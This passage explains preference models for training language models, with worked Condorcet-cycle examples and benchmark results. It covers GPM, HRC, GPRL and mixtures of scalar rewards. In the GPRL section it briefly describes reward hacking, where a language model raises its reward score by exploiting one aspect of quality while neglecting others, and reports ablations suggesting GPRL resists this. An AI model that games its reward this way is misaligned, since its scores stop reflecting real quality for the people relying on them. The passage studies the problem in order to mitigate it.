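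A scalar reward model with as many extra parameters as the model that can store cycles would be a fairer baseline for measuring the effect of capacity. Researchers would need human labels with confirmed majority cycles to measure the effect of cycles.

### Training a language model on the scores

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* trains a language model with GPM by sampling several responses to a prompt, averaging each response's scores against the group, and making responses with high averages more likely. If A, B and C from Condorcet's profile appear equally often, all three averages are zero and the cycle has no effect. If A becomes more common, C's average rises because C beats A.

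The paper used AlpacaEval 2.0 to compare language models trained with GPM and with Bradley-Terry rewards in four settings. After three rounds of training, the GPM versions had higher win rates in every setting, by 0.7 to 4 points. But they also wrote longer answers, and their length-adjusted win rates were lower in every setting, by 1.4 to 4.5 points.

HRC did better on the length-adjusted measure. With preference models based on Gemma 2B, the trained language model won 43.0 percent of comparisons using HRC, 40.3 percent using GPM and 40.1 percent using Bradley-Terry. With preference models based on Llama, it won 40.6 percent using HRC, no better than with Bradley-Terry.

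The HRC paper also tests changing the weights of the two parts during training. In the first round, the schedule doubles the weight of the scalar reward and leaves out the cyclic part. By the third round, the weights are 1.58 for the reward and 0.42 for the cyclic part. This schedule raised the Gemma result from 43.0 to 44.8 percent and the Llama result from 40.6 to 41.9 percent. Reversing it, so that training began with only the cyclic part, lowered the Llama result to 38.7 percent. The language models therefore did best when the cyclic part had less influence, which makes it unlikely that cycles explain most of HRC's advantage.

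Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, report much larger gains. Their method, GPRL, uses a GPM with three planes as follows:

1. Sample eight responses to a prompt.
2. In each plane, average each response's scores against the other seven.
3. Rescale the averages so that they have the same spread in every plane.
4. Add up the planes, using weights that the GPM calculates from the prompt, and make responses with high totals more likely.

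GPRL also monitors whether the differences between responses are becoming concentrated in one plane. If they are, it reduces that plane's weight and strengthens the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Umer and colleagues compared GPRL with GRPO, a standard algorithm that also samples groups of responses. GRPO used a Bradley-Terry reward. Both algorithms started from Llama 3 8B and used 8-billion-parameter preference models trained on Skywork-Reward.

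| Benchmark | GRPO with Bradley-Terry | GPRL |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-adjusted win rate | 41.9% | 56.5% |
| Arena-Hard v2, win rate | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| MT-Bench, score | 7.69 | 8.33 |
| WildBench, score | 35.4 | 38.0 |

GPRL's answers were also shorter on AlpacaEval, at 1,600 tokens on average compared with 1,893.

Umer and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to resistance to reward hacking, where a language model raises its score by exploiting one aspect of quality and neglecting the rest. Their other experiments support this. Rescaling all the planes together instead of separately lowered the AlpacaEval score by about 4 points and made the answers longer. Turning off the monitoring lowered the score by 3.7 points after three passes through the training data and by 8.7 points after five.

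Storing cycles can't account for most of the improvement. GPRL scored 44.2 percent on AlpacaEval with one plane, which is enough to store a three-way cycle, and 56.5 percent with three. Extra planes can store more complicated cycles, but they also provide several measures of quality that are hard to exploit at once. Several scalar rewards, each rescaled separately, might work just as well, but the study's five baselines don't include this setup.

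The rescaling can also turn a cycle into noise. Suppose the eight responses are three copies of A, three of B and two of C, and one plane stores Condorcet's cycle. A's average score is 0.10, B's is −0.10 and C's is 0. These averages differ only because eight responses can't be split evenly among A, B and C. Rescaling raises A's score to 1.15 and lowers B's to −1.15, as if there were a real difference in quality.

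### Several rewards instead of one

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* (Halpern et al.) proposes keeping several scalar rewards and giving each a weight. The aim is for the total weight of the rewards that favour y over y′ to equal the share of people who prefer y. Each reward ranks the responses consistently, but the ensemble (or mixture) of rewards can reproduce a cycle.

Condorcet's profile needs three rewards, each with a weight of one third:

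| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Reward 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Rewards 1 and 3 rank A above B, rewards 1 and 2 rank B above C, and rewards 2 and 3 rank C above A. Each majority is two thirds, as in the original profile.

To preserve the cycle, the developer has to combine the rewards' choices, because averaging the rewards themselves gives A, B and C a score of 1 each. If each reward predicts shares through the Bradley-Terry formula, the gaps between scores also need to be large to produce clear majorities. With the gaps in the table, the average prediction is a 53 percent majority at each step of the cycle. Multiplying all the rewards by five raises it to 66 percent.

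GPM can store some patterns that a mixture of consistent rankings can't. With λ = 2.54, the three vectors at 120 degrees predict a 90 percent majority at each step of the cycle. If each person ranks the three options consistently, the majorities can't all exceed two-thirds. This limit is useful when annotators are consistent, because it stops the mixture from fitting patterns they couldn't produce. If the labels come from an AI judge whose own choices are cyclic, GPM may fit them better. However, Chawla and colleagues found that mixtures of rankings often predicted language models' choices well.

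### What pairwise labels can't reveal about groups

Condorcet's profile is an unusually strong case for treating each reward in a mixture as the preferences of a real group of people. If everyone has a consistent ranking, only three equal groups, each holding one of the profile's three rankings, can produce its pairwise preference shares.

Most shares are compatible with many different populations. An even split on every pair among A, B and C could come from either of these:

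- Half the people rank A, B, C and half rank C, B, A.
- Half the people rank B, C, A and half rank A, C, B.

Nobody in the first population likes B best, but half the people in the second do. People indifferent among all three responses would produce the same even splits if they chose at random.

Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that pairwise preferences alone can't identify the types of annotator in a mixed population. They also mention a version of DPO that estimates a mixture of types by expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating which type produced each label and refitting a model for each type. This method can find a mixture that fits the labels, but that doesn't prove the types are real.

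Collecting two comparisons from each annotator can reveal types of annotator that one comparison each can't. Suppose every annotator compares A with B and B with C. In one population, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, while in another, everyone who prefers A to B prefers C to B. Knowing which labels came from the same person makes it possible to tell these populations apart. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, asking annotators to pick the best of three responses can also identify the types.

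Because of the uncertainty about groups, the pairwise shares in the five-response example don't determine how many annotators rank A first. Of the 300 annotators, 147 rank D first, and 100 prefer A to B and B to C. If all 100 rank D first, A is nobody's favourite, but if none of them do, A is the favourite of 100 people. All ten preference shares are the same in both cases.

A developer might use the mixture by picking one of its rewards at random, in proportion to the weights, and giving the response it ranks highest. D would then appear 49 percent of the time in both cases, but A would appear either never or a third of the time, depending on which mixture training found. The maximal lottery avoids this ambiguity because it uses only the shares.
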